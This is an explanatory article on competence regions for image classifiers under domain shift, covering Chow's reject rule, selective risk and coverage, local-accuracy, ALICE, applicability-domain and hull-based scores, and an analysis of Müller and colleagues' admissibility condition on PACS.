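# Competence Regions: Where a Trained Classifier Can Be Trusted Under Domain Shift

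## Classifiers, unseen domains and the option to decline

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. An image classifier, for instance, takes a picture and outputs a label such as "dog" or "guitar". Engineers train a neural network to do this by giving it many labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the correct ones. They then measure its accuracy, the share of labels it gets right, on examples they held back from training. This accuracy is a fair guide to later performance as long as later inputs come from the same sources as the training examples, but often they do not. If a hospital sends scans from a machine that was not represented in the training data, for example, the measured accuracy may no longer apply.

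One remedy is to let the system decline to classify some inputs. It computes a number for each input, accepts the classifier's label if the number passes a threshold, and otherwise hands the input to a person or a slower procedure. The inputs whose labels it accepts form the classifier's competence region. The difficulty is defining this region from training data alone so that it still separates correct labels from incorrect ones on data from an unseen domain.

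### A classifier meets its first cartoons

Da Li and three colleagues introduced PACS, an image collection that became a standard test bed for this problem, in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017). PACS is named after its four styles, or domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. It contains 1,670 photos, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, according to *Fuse and Attend* (2022). Every style has the same seven classes, which *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) lists as dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person.

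Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, trained a network on the photos, paintings and sketches and then ran it on the cartoons. They sorted the cartoons by distance from the nearest training image, measured inside the network. They show nine cartoons from the near end, all of which the network labelled correctly, and nine from the far end, of which it labelled two correctly. These eighteen cartoons come from the two extremes, so they can only illustrate the idea. In the wider results, median accuracy was roughly 15 to 19 percentage points lower on cartoons than on the training domains.

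Users can't detect this drop from the output, because the network labels a difficult cartoon in the same format as an easy photo. Müller and colleagues call these errors "silent failures". They are silent because of how a network arrives at a label.

Most of the network's layers serve to turn pixels into a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, the features, which appear in the second-to-last layer. The last layer then computes one weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums are the logits, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. A final formula, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

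p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the logit of class k, and K is the number of classes. Suppose the classifier gives a cartoon a logit of 4 for dog, 2 for horse, 1 for elephant and 0 for each of the other four classes. The softmax gives dog about 0.79 and horse about 0.11.

For images much like the training images, the 0.79 may be roughly the probability that the picture shows a dog. It can be misleading for other images because the seven numbers add up to one for every input, including a picture of a bicycle. They also depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting ten from all seven logits still gives dog 0.79, so the softmax removes any sign of a poor fit that lies in the overall level of the logits.

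### What can change, and what the engineer can see of it

The cartoons are a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, the correct label for a drawing of a dog is still "dog". Every cartoon in PACS has a correct label on the network's list, though the network may not predict it.

New-class shift occurs when inputs come from classes that were not in the training data. None of the network's labels is correct for these inputs, so it can avoid an error only by declining to answer. Müller and colleagues call a test "closed world" if it contains only known classes and "open world" if it also contains unknown ones. They built an open-world version of PACS by adding pictures of alarm clocks, ambulances, bears and other things outside its seven classes. In practice, both kinds of shift can occur together,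 since a new hospital may have a different scanner and also patients with diseases missing from the training data.

How much an engineer can do about either depends on what data is available beforehand. In domain adaptation, the engineer has unlabelled inputs from the new domain, such as a folder of cartoons with no captions. The engineer can compare the features of cartoons with those of photos, or continue training on the cartoons with the network's own guesses as provisional labels. In domain generalization, the engineer has no labels or pictures from the new domain, so the classifier and any rule for declining must be final before the first cartoon arrives. Such a domain is an *unseen domain* in the strict sense.

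This distinction is easy to miss when reading experiments, because researchers who test on cartoons have labeled cartoons and can plot how well any limit would have worked. Someone deploying the classifier has to choose a limit without such a plot.

### Chow's rule

The option to decline is much older than today's neural networks. In 1957 C. K. Chow, of the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and noisy electronics made some characters ambiguous, and Chow wanted to know when a machine should refuse to read one. Chow assigned a loss to each possible outcome, because misreading a four as a nine may do more damage than misreading it as an asterisk, and looked for the system with the smallest expected loss. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), a collection edited by Ashok Agrawala, reprints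 the resulting paper.

Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, sets out the simplified version in common use today. A correct label costs 0, a wrong label costs 1, and declining costs a fixed amount c. Take an input x and let p_max(x) be the true probability of its most likely class. Accepting that class as the answer has an expected cost of 1 − p_max(x), the chance of being wrong. Declining costs c. Declining is therefore cheaper exactly when 1 − p_max(x) > c, which gives Chow's rule:

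decline when p_max(x) < 1 − c

If declining is a tenth as bad as an error (c = 0.1), the system should answer only when the top class has a probability of at least 0.9. The cartoon with 0.79 for dog would go to a person. At c = 0.3 the threshold falls to 0.7, and the system would accept the label, provided that 0.79 is the true probability. With seven classes the top probability is never below 1/7, so the rule never declines when c is 6/7 or more.

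No other rule does better on average under these penalties, because this one picks the action with the lower expected penalty for each input. But it treats all doubtful inputs alike, and under domain shift the reason for the doubt matters. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in separating ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. An input is ambiguous if it falls where classes overlap, like a smudged numeral halfway between a four and a nine. It is novel if it falls where there was little or no training data. Chow's machine dealt with ambiguous inputs, but a network given cartoons for the first time also has to handle many novel ones.

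### Coverage, selective risk and ten images

Chow's rule requires a penalty for declining, which many users would struggle to set. They may find it easier to say how many errors they can tolerate or how many inputs they can check by hand. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, provide a framework that suits such users. They describe a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g is a selection function that gives, for each input, the probability that the system accepts f's label. In most applications g is either 0 or 1, depending on whether some score passes a threshold.

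Two quantities describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts:

coverage = E[g(X)]

Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs:

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

X is a random input, Y its correct label, and E the average over the distribution that inputs and labels come from. With a loss ℓ of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among accepted inputs. Without the division by coverage, a system could lower its risk just by accepting fewer inputs, even if it could not tell which ones it was likely to get wrong.

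A small example shows how the two change together. Suppose a classifier labels ten images, and a score orders them from least to most suspect. With 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, the sequence is 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. Raising the limit on the score accepts the images one at a time, from left to right.

| Images accepted | Label of the last one | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted images | Selective risk |
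|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | correct | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | correct | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | correct | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 6 | correct | 60% | 83% | 17% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 71% | 29% |
| 8 | correct | 80% | 75% | 25% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Accuracy is 60% if the system answers everything and 80% if it answers only the better half. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here the curve rises overall but dips in places. For example, the system gets the fourth image wrong and the next two right, so risk falls from 25% to 17% as coverage grows.

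Different users will stop at different points on this curve. With a penalty of 0.2 for each declined image, accepting three images and declining seven gives the lowest total penalty, 1.4. With a penalty of 0.4, accepting six is best, with one error and four refusals for a total of 2.6. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative that doesn't require a penalty for declining, which is to fix the highest tolerable selective risk and then maximize coverage. With a ceiling of 20%, that again means accepting six images. A search that stopped the first time risk exceeded the ceiling would have accepted only three.

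Researchers often compare two scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which doesn't require choosing a stopping point. AURC is the selective risk averaged over all thresholds, and lower is better. For the ten images, it is the mean of the last column, about 0.19. A random ordering would average 0.40, the classifier's plain error rate. A perfect ordering, with all six correct images ahead of the four wrong ones, would still score about 0.11 because the four errors are included at full coverage. AURC therefore depends on both the classifier and the score, so comparing it across classifiers of unequal accuracy can be misleading.

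AURC depends only on the order of the images when sorted by score, so any transformation that keeps this order, such as doubling every score, leaves AURC unchanged. A score can therefore have an excellent AURC even if nobody knows which value corresponds to a 10% error rate.

### Why Chow's rule does not settle the matter

Chow's 1957 paper assumes that the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise are known. That assumption is reasonable for a cheque reader with one typeface, but not for a network on an unseen domain. Müller and colleagues say they do not use Chow's rule to set the limit because they cannot compute the optimal threshold without the test distribution.

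Part of the difficulty is in estimating the probabilities. Under pure covariate shift, the true probability of each label given the input does not change, so the limit 1 − c would still be correct for cartoons if the engineer knew that probability. But the engineer has only a softmax output fitted to photos, paintings and sketches, and the training data do little to constrain it in other domains. Errors in the estimates cause problems even without shift. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Rabanser warns that under shift, a system may decline far too often or accept inputs well outside its training data. New-class shift is worse still, because a softmax over seven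 known classes cannot assign any probability to an eighth.

The other part concerns the mix of inputs, and it would remain even with perfect probabilities. Suppose easy images have a 5% chance of error and hard ones 30%. If nine in ten are easy, accepting everything gives an error rate of 7.5%, which is under a ceiling of 10%. If only four in ten are easy in the new domain, the same policy gives 20%, even though no image has become harder. The mix therefore matters to users who have set a ceiling on errors, but not to those who have set a fixed penalty for declining, since Chow's rule weighs each input alone.

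Unlabelled data from the new domain would help with the mix. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows that the optimum system's error rate can be calculated from its rejection rates, without labels. In a 1972 paper, also in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell turned this into a check on whether an assumed model fits unlabelled samples. They also found that the method understated the true error when the model's parameters were estimated. In domain generalization, even this flawed check cannot be run beforehand, because there are no samples from the new domain.

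Müller and colleagues therefore replace the exact probability of error with a score computed from the trained network and a single input. This score should be higher where the network is more likely to be wrong.

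## What it means for a classifier to be competent in a region

Researchers use "competence" to mean several things. Some mean that a classifier's answers are usually correct, and others mean only that the input resembles the training data. An image can meet one definition but not the other, so the definition affects which images the system accepts. An engineer therefore has to decide what a competence score should measure before choosing one.

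### Accuracy among the nearest neighbours

In the mid-1990s, Kevin Woods was developing software to mark abnormal pixels in digital mammograms. He had six trained classifiers, and none was best at every setting. *Combination of Multiple Classifiers Using Local Accuracy Estimates* (Woods, Bowyer and Kegelmeyer, 1996) proposed using, for each pixel, the classifier that had been most accurate on similar pixels. This approach is known as dynamic classifier selection.

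In Woods (1995), *Computer-aided Diagnosis and Automated Screening of Digital Mammograms*, six classifiers label each pixel. If they all agree, the system keeps their label. If they disagree, it finds the K training pixels nearest to the new one for each classifier, using the measurements that classifier relies on. It then estimates the classifier's accuracy on those neighbours in one of two ways. Overall local accuracy is the share of all K neighbours that the classifier labels correctly. Local class accuracy is the share it labels correctly among only those neighbours to which it gives the same label as it gives the new pixel.

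Suppose K is 10 and a classifier calls the new pixel abnormal. It labels eight of the ten neighbours correctly, so its overall local accuracy is 0.8. But it calls four of the ten abnormal, and two of those are normal, so its local class accuracy is 0.5. Near this pixel, its "abnormal" labels are therefore much less reliable than its labels overall. Local class accuracy did better in Woods's experiments, although not by a statistically significant margin. At settings that caught more than 80% of abnormal pixels, the combined system's false positive rate was 0.5 to 2 percentage points below that of the best single classifier, or 10,000 to 60,000 fewer false positives in an image of two or three million pixels. Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997) also reported favourable results on five real data sets in *Combination of multiple classifiers using local accuracy estimates*.

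Later researchers call the set of K neighbours the "region of competence". They measure a classifier's competence in this region, and every input has one, even an input whose neighbours the classifier gets entirely wrong. A region of competence is therefore different from a competence region in the sense of a set of accepted inputs. Local accuracy is measured over the neighbours, so it may not match the classifier's result on the input itself. Cruz, Zakane and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN*, give an example with four classifiers and an input near a class boundary. One classifier is right about all the neighbours and the input. Another is right about the input with a local accuracy of only 0.33, while the two with local accuracies of 0.85 and 0.57 are wrong about it.

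This definition needs labelled examples near the input, preferably ones that the classifier did not train on. A network that has memorised its training set has a local accuracy of 1 everywhere on that set. Cruz and colleagues reserve half of their data for measuring competence. Nearby labelled examples are harder to find when the input comes from an unseen domain. If that domain is cartoons, the nearest labelled neighbours are photos, paintings and sketches, and the method finds K of them however far away they are.

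### The probability of a small enough error

Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, define competence at a single input. They start from an error function E, which compares the true answer f(x) with the classifier's output f̂(x) and gives a number from zero upwards. The error is infinite if the true class is missing from the classifier's list. The user chooses a tolerance δ, and the classifier's δ-competence at x is the probability that the error stays below it:

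δ-competence at x = P( E(f(x), f̂(x)) < δ | x, f̂ )

The user also chooses a minimum probability ε. The classifier is "δ-ε competent" at x if its δ-competence there exceeds ε. δ-competence is a probability because the user does not know the true answer at x; if they did, competence would be either yes or no.

Confidence in the usual sense is a special case of competence. If the error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then for any δ between 0 and 1, δ-competence is the probability that the label is correct. Setting ε to 1 − c then gives Chow's rule, applied to the label the network chose. Other error functions are stricter. Cross-entropy error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, so a tolerance of 0.2 requires a probability above about 0.82. The cartoon that the softmax scored 0.79 for dog would fail this test even if it does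 show a dog.

To use the definition, the engineer needs a way of estimating this probability without the label. Rajendran and LeVine's estimator, ALICE, multiplies two quantities, which can be called typicality and class agreement:

ALICE(x) = typicality(x) × Σ_j 1[E(class j, f̂(x)) < δ] · p̂(class j | x)

The typicality score uses a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the features of each class. It measures how far x lies from the centre of each class, adjusting for how much the class varies in each direction. It then converts each distance into the share of training images that lie farther out, and keeps the largest share over all classes. The class-agreement score uses a simple second classifier, such as logistic regression, trained on the features. It adds up the probabilities this classifier gives to the classes for which the network's output would be within the tolerance. With the right-or-wrong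 error, this sum is the probability given to the network's own label.

Suppose only 4% of the training images lie farther out than a certain cartoon, and the second classifier gives dog a probability of 0.8. ALICE is then 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032, although the network may well be right that the cartoon shows a dog. Rajendran and LeVine split the probability of a small error into a part for inputs from the training distribution and a part for all others. The value is low because they assumed the second part to be zero. They considered it impossible to estimate from training data and preferred to underestimate competence. The estimate for an unfamiliar input therefore depends largely on distance, although their definition of competence concerns errors.

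One experiment with ALICE shows how much the error function matters. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers. The error was 1 if the true class was missing from the network's list and 0 otherwise. When only a tenth of the test images came from CIFAR-10, ALICE ranked them with an average precision of 0.868 (1 is perfect), against 0.458 for the softmax. Without the typicality factor, ALICE scored 0.100, no better than chance. However, with this error function every class on the list counts as no error, so class agreement equals 1 for every image and the experiment tests only whether typicality can pick out new classes.

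Other experiments tested whether ALICE predicts errors on known classes without a change of domain. For a well-trained network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ALICE and the softmax scored almost the same, 0.978 and 0.975. The gap was wider for an overfitted network, where ALICE scored 0.738 and the softmax 0.659.

### Resemblance to the training data

Chemists use models that predict a compound's properties from its structure, and they usually call the range of compounds for which such a model is reliable its "applicability domain". In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) describe a similar idea for environmental maps. To make such a map, researchers train a model on field samples and predict a value for every location from variables such as temperature and rainfall. Meyer and Pebesma cite a global map of soil nematodes that includes predictions for central Africa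 and north-east Asia, although the training data had no samples from either region.

They define a model's "area of applicability" by how closely each location resembles the training data. The measure of difference is their dissimilarity index, which they compute in four steps:

1. Standardise each predictor variable by subtracting its mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
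2. Multiply each variable by its importance in the model. One measure of importance is how much the model's error grows when the values of that variable are shuffled.
3. Find the distance from the new location to the nearest training point, in terms of these weighted variables and not in kilometres.
4. Divide by the average distance between pairs of training points.

A location with the same predictor values as a training point has an index of 0. An index above 1 means that the nearest training point is farther away than the average distance between training points. In one illustration, the average distance is 124.1 and a new point lies 114.05 from its nearest training point, which gives an index of 0.92.

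The cutoff comes from cross-validation, in which the researcher divides the training data into groups called folds and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. Meyer and Pebesma compute an index for every training point using the nearest point in a different fold. They set the cutoff at the largest index that is not an outlier, where an outlier is a value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. If the middle half of the values runs from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, anything above 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7 is an outlier. A preprint of the article (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) used the 95th percentile instead. Müller and colleagues also use the 95th percentile for their standard threshold, α95, which accepts 95% of the data from the training domains.

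Inside the area, the model's average error should be comparable to its cross-validation error, though individual predictions can still be far off. Both the area and the cross-validation error depend on how the folds are chosen. In one simulation, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. When they assigned points to folds at random, most points had a very similar point in another fold. The cross-validation error was 0.019, the area was small, and the true error inside it was 0.022. When they held out whole clusters, the cross-validation error rose to 0.036, the area was much larger, and the true error inside it was 0.046. The true error was roughly comparable to the cross-validation error in both cases, but a user who wanted to map new regions would need the larger area. With PACS, the corresponding choice is between holding out random images and holding out a whole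 style.

The area of applicability is calculated from distances and a set of weights, without labels near the new input. But it relies on a single nearest neighbour, which may be an isolated or unrepresentative example. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, give a hypothetical case in which a new point lies close to one stray training example of class 3, while the wider neighbourhood suggests class 2. The point is inside the area, but most classifiers would misclassify it. Schumacher and colleagues propose also counting the training points within the cutoff distance. In their illustration, the count is one for this point and eight for a better-supported one.

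### Hulls and boundaries

*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) uses the geometry of a network's features. A decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the largest logit. The convex hull of a class is the smallest convex shape that contains all its training points. A point deep inside the dog class's hull and far from any boundary is a clear case, while a point outside every hull and close to a boundary is doubtful.

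Yousefzadeh combines four distances into a measure of ambiguity:

ambiguity(x) = [ (h + κ)(g + κ) / (b · m) ]^r

Here h is the distance to the nearest class hull, g the distance to the nearest training point, b the distance to the nearest decision boundary, and m the difference between the distances to the two nearest hulls. The constants κ and r are positive, and κ is small. The system gives no answer if the ambiguity exceeds a threshold. Yousefzadeh suggests choosing the threshold that best separates known errors from correct answers or, if no errors are known, using a high percentile of the training data's ambiguity, such as the 99th.

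The distance g is included because a hull can contain large gaps. Suppose a medical model's training data cover only patients aged 5 to 10 and 80 to 90. A patient aged 40 may lie inside the hull, yet no training patient is close in age. Meyer and Pebesma used the distance to the nearest training point instead of hulls for the same reason.

A point's distance to the hull of the training data provides information that its softmax values don't. Yousefzadeh proves that the largest softmax value must be high far from the decision boundaries, whether or not any training data is nearby. In one ten-class network, every point at least 5.07 units from a boundary receives a softmax value of at least 0.90. The hull of that network's training data is 10.4 units across, in a feature space 110 units across, so many points far from the data can receive high softmax values.

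An engineer can compute the ambiguity from the training features, their labels and the last layer's weights, without labelled examples from the new domain. The ambiguity ranks inputs from clear to doubtful, but has no stated error rate. Yousefzadeh's preprint has an empty results section, so it reports no test of this ranking. A shorter version of the formula keeps only h and b. Its weakness is that, leaving κ aside, it gives the same ambiguity to a point 2 units from the hull and 1 from a boundary as to a point 40 units from the hull and 20 from a boundary.

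### Any score with a threshold

Müller and colleagues define the competence region of a classifier c through a score s_c and a threshold α:

X_c(α) = {x : s_c(x) ≤ α}

A competence region is a sublevel set, meaning the set of all inputs whose score is at most α. Raising α can add inputs to the region but never remove them. The region could consist of separate areas around different kinds of training image.

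This definition includes the others, since s_c can be one minus the local accuracy, one minus the δ-competence, the dissimilarity index or the ambiguity. But the formula doesn't require s_c to have any connection to correctness. If s_c(x) were the size of the image file, X_c(α) would still be a well-defined region, and α95 would still accept 95% of the data from the training domains. Müller and colleagues connect the score to correctness by assuming that familiarity with an input is equivalent to competence, and by requiring accuracy inside the region to fall as α rises, which experiments can check.

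Computing the region takes only a score and some data from the training domains. How much a user can expect of the accepted answers depends on the score.

### Distances between inputs or between features

Most of these definitions rely on distances, and the engineer has to choose what to measure them between. The word "feature" can mislead here. Woods used it for each of the 63 measurements that a program computed for every pixel by a fixed procedure, whereas a neural network learns during training how to compute its features.

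Distances between raw inputs work reasonably well if each input variable means something by itself, as rainfall does. Meyer and Pebesma's weights correct for variables that the model hardly uses. In their case study, weighting raised the correlation between the index and the true error from 0.62 to 0.71. They also wanted a method that suits random forests, which are built from decision trees and have no layer of learned features.

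Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are. Moving a guitar slightly to the left changes many pixel values but not the content, while two unrelated objects against the same white background may differ in few pixels. Yousefzadeh uses features instead, arguing that the content of an image lies in the relations between groups of pixels. Rajendran and LeVine tried ALICE at different layers and got the best results from the second-to-last layer.

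However, if two images have identical features, the network gives them the same label, and any score computed from features or logits is the same for both. A network trained to tell dogs from horses and guitars may not represent the difference between a dog and a wolf, because its training did not require it. If it maps a wolf to the features of a dog, it will label the wolf as a dog, and no such score can detect the error.

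Distances can also change while the classifier stays the same. Suppose an engineer multiplies one feature by ten and divides the corresponding weights in the last layer by ten. The logits stay the same, but ordinary distances in feature space change, so some images may enter the region and others may leave it. ALICE avoids this problem because its distance adjusts for the spread of the features. Meyer and Pebesma's preprint describes a similar effect in input space, where taking the logarithm of a predictor does not change a random forest's predictions but can strongly alter the area of applicability.

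### Three inputs that separate the definitions

Three images show where the definitions differ. The first is a cartoon dog that the network correctly labels "dog", although its style is far from anything in the training data. The second is a photo of a dog that the network labels "horse", although it resembles many training photos. The third is a photo of a bicycle, for which none of the network's labels is correct. The table assumes that distance is measured between features, each prediction is scored as right or wrong, and the threshold is strict.

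| Definition | Unusual cartoon, correct label | Ordinary photo, wrong label | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | accepts if the network is right about the nearest labelled images | accepts unless the network also mislabels similar photos | accepts if the network is right about the nearest labelled images |
| δ-competence, true answer known | accepts | declines | declines |
| ALICE's estimate | declines | accepts unless the photo lies where classes overlap | declines if the features are atypical |
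| Area of applicability | declines | accepts | declines if the features are far from the training data |
| Yousefzadeh's ambiguity | usually declines | declines if the photo is close to a boundary | declines if the features are far from the hulls or close to a boundary |

Müller and colleagues' definition has no row of its own because its verdict depends entirely on the score.

Only δ-competence with a known answer handles all three images correctly, but it does so trivially, because anyone who knows the answer doesn't need the classifier. When the answer is unknown, even a perfect estimate of δ-competence would let some errors through. If the network is right about nine in ten photos of a certain kind, a system that requires a probability of 0.8 should accept all of them, including those the network gets wrong. The area of applicability also allows such errors, because it concerns only average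 performance. One mislabelled photo is therefore not evidence against either, and a fair test needs many accepted images.

Definitions based on similarity can reject the unusual cartoon even when the classifier would label it correctly. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge in their preprint that a location very different from the training data need not have a large error, but they exclude it because nobody knows how well the model does there. This caution makes sense for a map that will guide conservation. In domain generalization, it could mean rejecting almost everything, because, as Müller and colleagues point out, nearly every input from a new domain is outside the training distribution. They want to keep the cartoons that the network can handle, so their score has to distinguish between degrees of unfamiliarity.

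The bicycle is the hardest case for local accuracy. The labelled data contain no bicycles, so its nearest neighbours all belong to known classes, and the network may label all of them correctly. The definitions based on distance do better if the bicycle's features lie far from those of the seven classes, as they may for an object so unlike a dog or a house. A wolf is harder for them because its features may lie among those of the dogs. Rajendran and LeVine's definition rules out competence on the wolf because the error is infinite, but ALICE could still give the wolf a high value.

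## What a score must do to mark out a region

A competence region is useful only if lowering its threshold α leaves a smaller set of inputs on which the classifier is more accurate. Müller and colleagues call an incompetence score "admissible" if accuracy inside the region on the new domain falls monotonically as α rises, and they require this for any mild covariate shift.

The requirement that accuracy "falls" has to mean that it actually drops. If accuracy could stay level, scores that are useless would also meet the requirement. For example, if the score is file size and is unrelated to correctness, each threshold accepts what amounts to a random sample, so accuracy is the same at every threshold. Even when accuracy does drop, it is a running average over the accepted inputs, which can hide mistakes in how the score orders them.

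### Accuracy at a score and accuracy up to a score

Let g(α) be the accuracy on inputs whose score is exactly α, and A(α) the accuracy on all inputs whose score is at most α, which is the accuracy inside the region. Let f be the density of the scores in the domain and F their cumulative distribution, so that F(α) is the coverage. (These letters have nothing to do with the pair (f, g) that makes up a selective classifier.) The accuracy inside the region is the average of g over the accepted scores, with t running from −∞ to α:

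A(α) = (1 / F(α)) · ∫ g(t) f(t) dt

The derivative of the integral is g(α) f(α), and the derivative of F is f. The quotient rule then gives

A′(α) = [ g(α) f(α) F(α) − f(α) ∫ g(t) f(t) dt ] / F(α)²

The remaining integral equals A(α) F(α), so this simplifies to

A′(α) = f(α) · (g(α) − A(α)) / F(α)

Since f and F are positive wherever there are data, the sign depends only on g(α) − A(α). Raising the threshold slightly admits inputs with accuracy g(α), which lower the average accuracy exactly when g(α) is less than A(α), the average for the inputs already inside.

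If g falls over the whole range, the inputs already in the region have lower scores than those being added, and the classifier is more likely to be right on them. A(α) is then above g(α), so A falls too. But A can also fall over the whole range when g does not. Suppose a score sorts a domain into three groups of equal size, on which the classifier's accuracy is 95%, 60% and 70%. The score has the last two groups in the wrong order, but accuracy inside the region still falls from 95% to 77.5% to 75%, because the first group's high accuracy keeps the average above 70% until the third group is added.

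| Group, from lowest score to highest | Accuracy in the group | Accuracy up to this group, equal sizes | Accuracy up to this group, sizes 10%, 60% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Second | 60% | 77.5% | 65% |
| Third | 70% | 75% | 66.5% |

The last column shows a domain in which the first group is rarer. Each group's accuracy is unchanged, but accuracy inside the region now rises when the third group enters. A change in the mix of groups can therefore surprise an engineer who has checked only A on the training domains, while one who has checked g would have seen the problem beforehand.

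The ten images used earlier to illustrate risk and coverage fail the requirement if one takes it literally, because accuracy rises at the fifth, sixth and eighth images. When images enter one at a time, the derivative becomes a simple update:

A_n = A_(n−1) + (y_n − A_(n−1)) / n

Here y_n is 1 if the n-th label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Any correct label that comes after an error therefore raises the accuracy, and the only way to avoid this is to place every correct label before every wrong one. Even an ideal score can't do that, because when it correctly places an image whose label has an 80% chance of being correct ahead of one with a 70% chance, the first label will be wrong and the second correct 14% of the time.

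The requirement makes sense only for probabilities, so testing it takes many images, sorted into groups. If the ten images are split into groups of three, three and four, the groups have accuracies of 100%, 67% and 25%, and the accuracy inside the region falls from 100% to 83% to 60%. If they are split into pairs, the accuracy inside the region still rises once. Ten images are too few to show whether the requirement holds. Even with thousands of images, the curves have small bumps, and Müller and colleagues describe theirs as behaving "relatively monotonically".

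### What Proposition 3.1 assumes

Müller and colleagues draw two consequences from admissibility in Proposition 3.1. A_ID is the classifier's accuracy on the training domains, and A_OOD is its accuracy on the whole new domain. A_ID(α) and A_OOD(α) are the same accuracies restricted to the region. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it.

- (a) Suppose there is a threshold α* such that, for every α up to α*, the training domains and the new domain have the same support and the same accuracy inside the region. Then A_OOD(α) ≥ A_ID for every α below α*.
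- (b) As α grows without limit, A_OOD(α) approaches A_OOD.

Part (b) holds because a high enough threshold accepts everything. It is true of any score, admissible or not. The proof of part (a) is one line:

A_OOD(α) = A_ID(α) ≥ A_ID

The equality is the assumption. The inequality holds because, on the training domains, accuracy inside the region falls towards A_ID as the threshold rises. This step uses admissibility on the training domains themselves, so "mild shift" has to include no shift. Equal support ensures that some of the new data fall inside the region. Without them, the denominator of A_OOD(α) would be zero.

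Part (a) is weak because it assumes most of what an engineer wants to know. Suppose a network is right on 92% of held-out photos, paintings and sketches, and on 97% of those inside the region. If the engineer already knew that the network was also right on 97% of the cartoons inside the region, the proposition would add only that this accuracy is higher than 92%. Checking the assumption requires labelled cartoons, which the engineer doesn't have because cartoons are the unseen domain.

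The condition on support is also demanding. It requires every cartoon in the region to be a picture that could have turned up in the training domains, but Müller and colleagues regard almost all inputs from a new domain as out-of-distribution. Even with equal support, accuracy could differ because the same pictures could occur in different proportions. In one of their test domains, no threshold on any of the scores they plotted brought accuracy up to the level of the training domains, which suggests that the assumption failed there.

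The paper never defines "mild". If accuracy rises with α in some new domain, one can conclude either that the score is not admissible or that the shift was not mild, so no single experiment can refute a claim of admissibility. Dropping the word would make the requirement very strict. A covariate shift may change the frequency of inputs in any way, and an extreme one could leave only two inputs, x and x′, with x having the lower score. Accuracy would then rise with α unless the classifier were at least as reliable on x as on x′. Since this applies to every pair, the score could never rank a less reliable input below a more reliable one in α.

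### The best possible ordering

An ordering of that kind is also the best one for a single fixed domain. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, show this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right about an input and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs among those it classifies correctly, and p_w(x) the density among those it classifies wrongly. The lemma says that, for any fixed share of correct labels that the system declines, it lets through the fewest wrong ones if it accepts the inputs with the highest ratio

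p_c(x) / p_w(x)

For example, suppose a network labels 100 pictures, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly, and that the pictures are of three kinds.

| Kind of picture | Correct | Wrong | Ratio of the shares | Ratio with three times as many blurred pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 24 | 1 | 30% / 5% = 6 | 8.57 |
| Cluttered | 40 | 9 | 50% / 45% = 1.11 | 1.59 |
| Blurred | 16 | 10 | 20% / 50% = 0.4 | 0.57 |

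If the system may give up 16 correct labels, it should decline the blurred pictures, which also removes ten errors. Giving up 16 correct labels among the cluttered pictures instead would remove only 3.6 errors on average.

Any increasing function of the ratio gives the same ordering and is equally good. One such function is q(x), the probability that the classifier is right about x. To see this, let p(x) be the density of all inputs and π the overall accuracy. By Bayes' rule, p_c(x) = p(x) q(x) / π and p_w(x) = p(x) (1 − q(x)) / (1 − π). Dividing one by the other gives

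p_c(x) / p_w(x) = [ q(x) / (1 − q(x)) ] · [ (1 − π) / π ]

The density p(x) cancels. Under a strict covariate shift, q(x) stays the same, because neither the label probabilities nor the classifier changes. Only π changes, which multiplies every ratio by the same constant. In the last column of the table, overall accuracy falls from 80% to about 74% and all three ratios grow by a factor of 1.43. The ideal ordering stays the same, with the clear pictures first and the blurred ones last.

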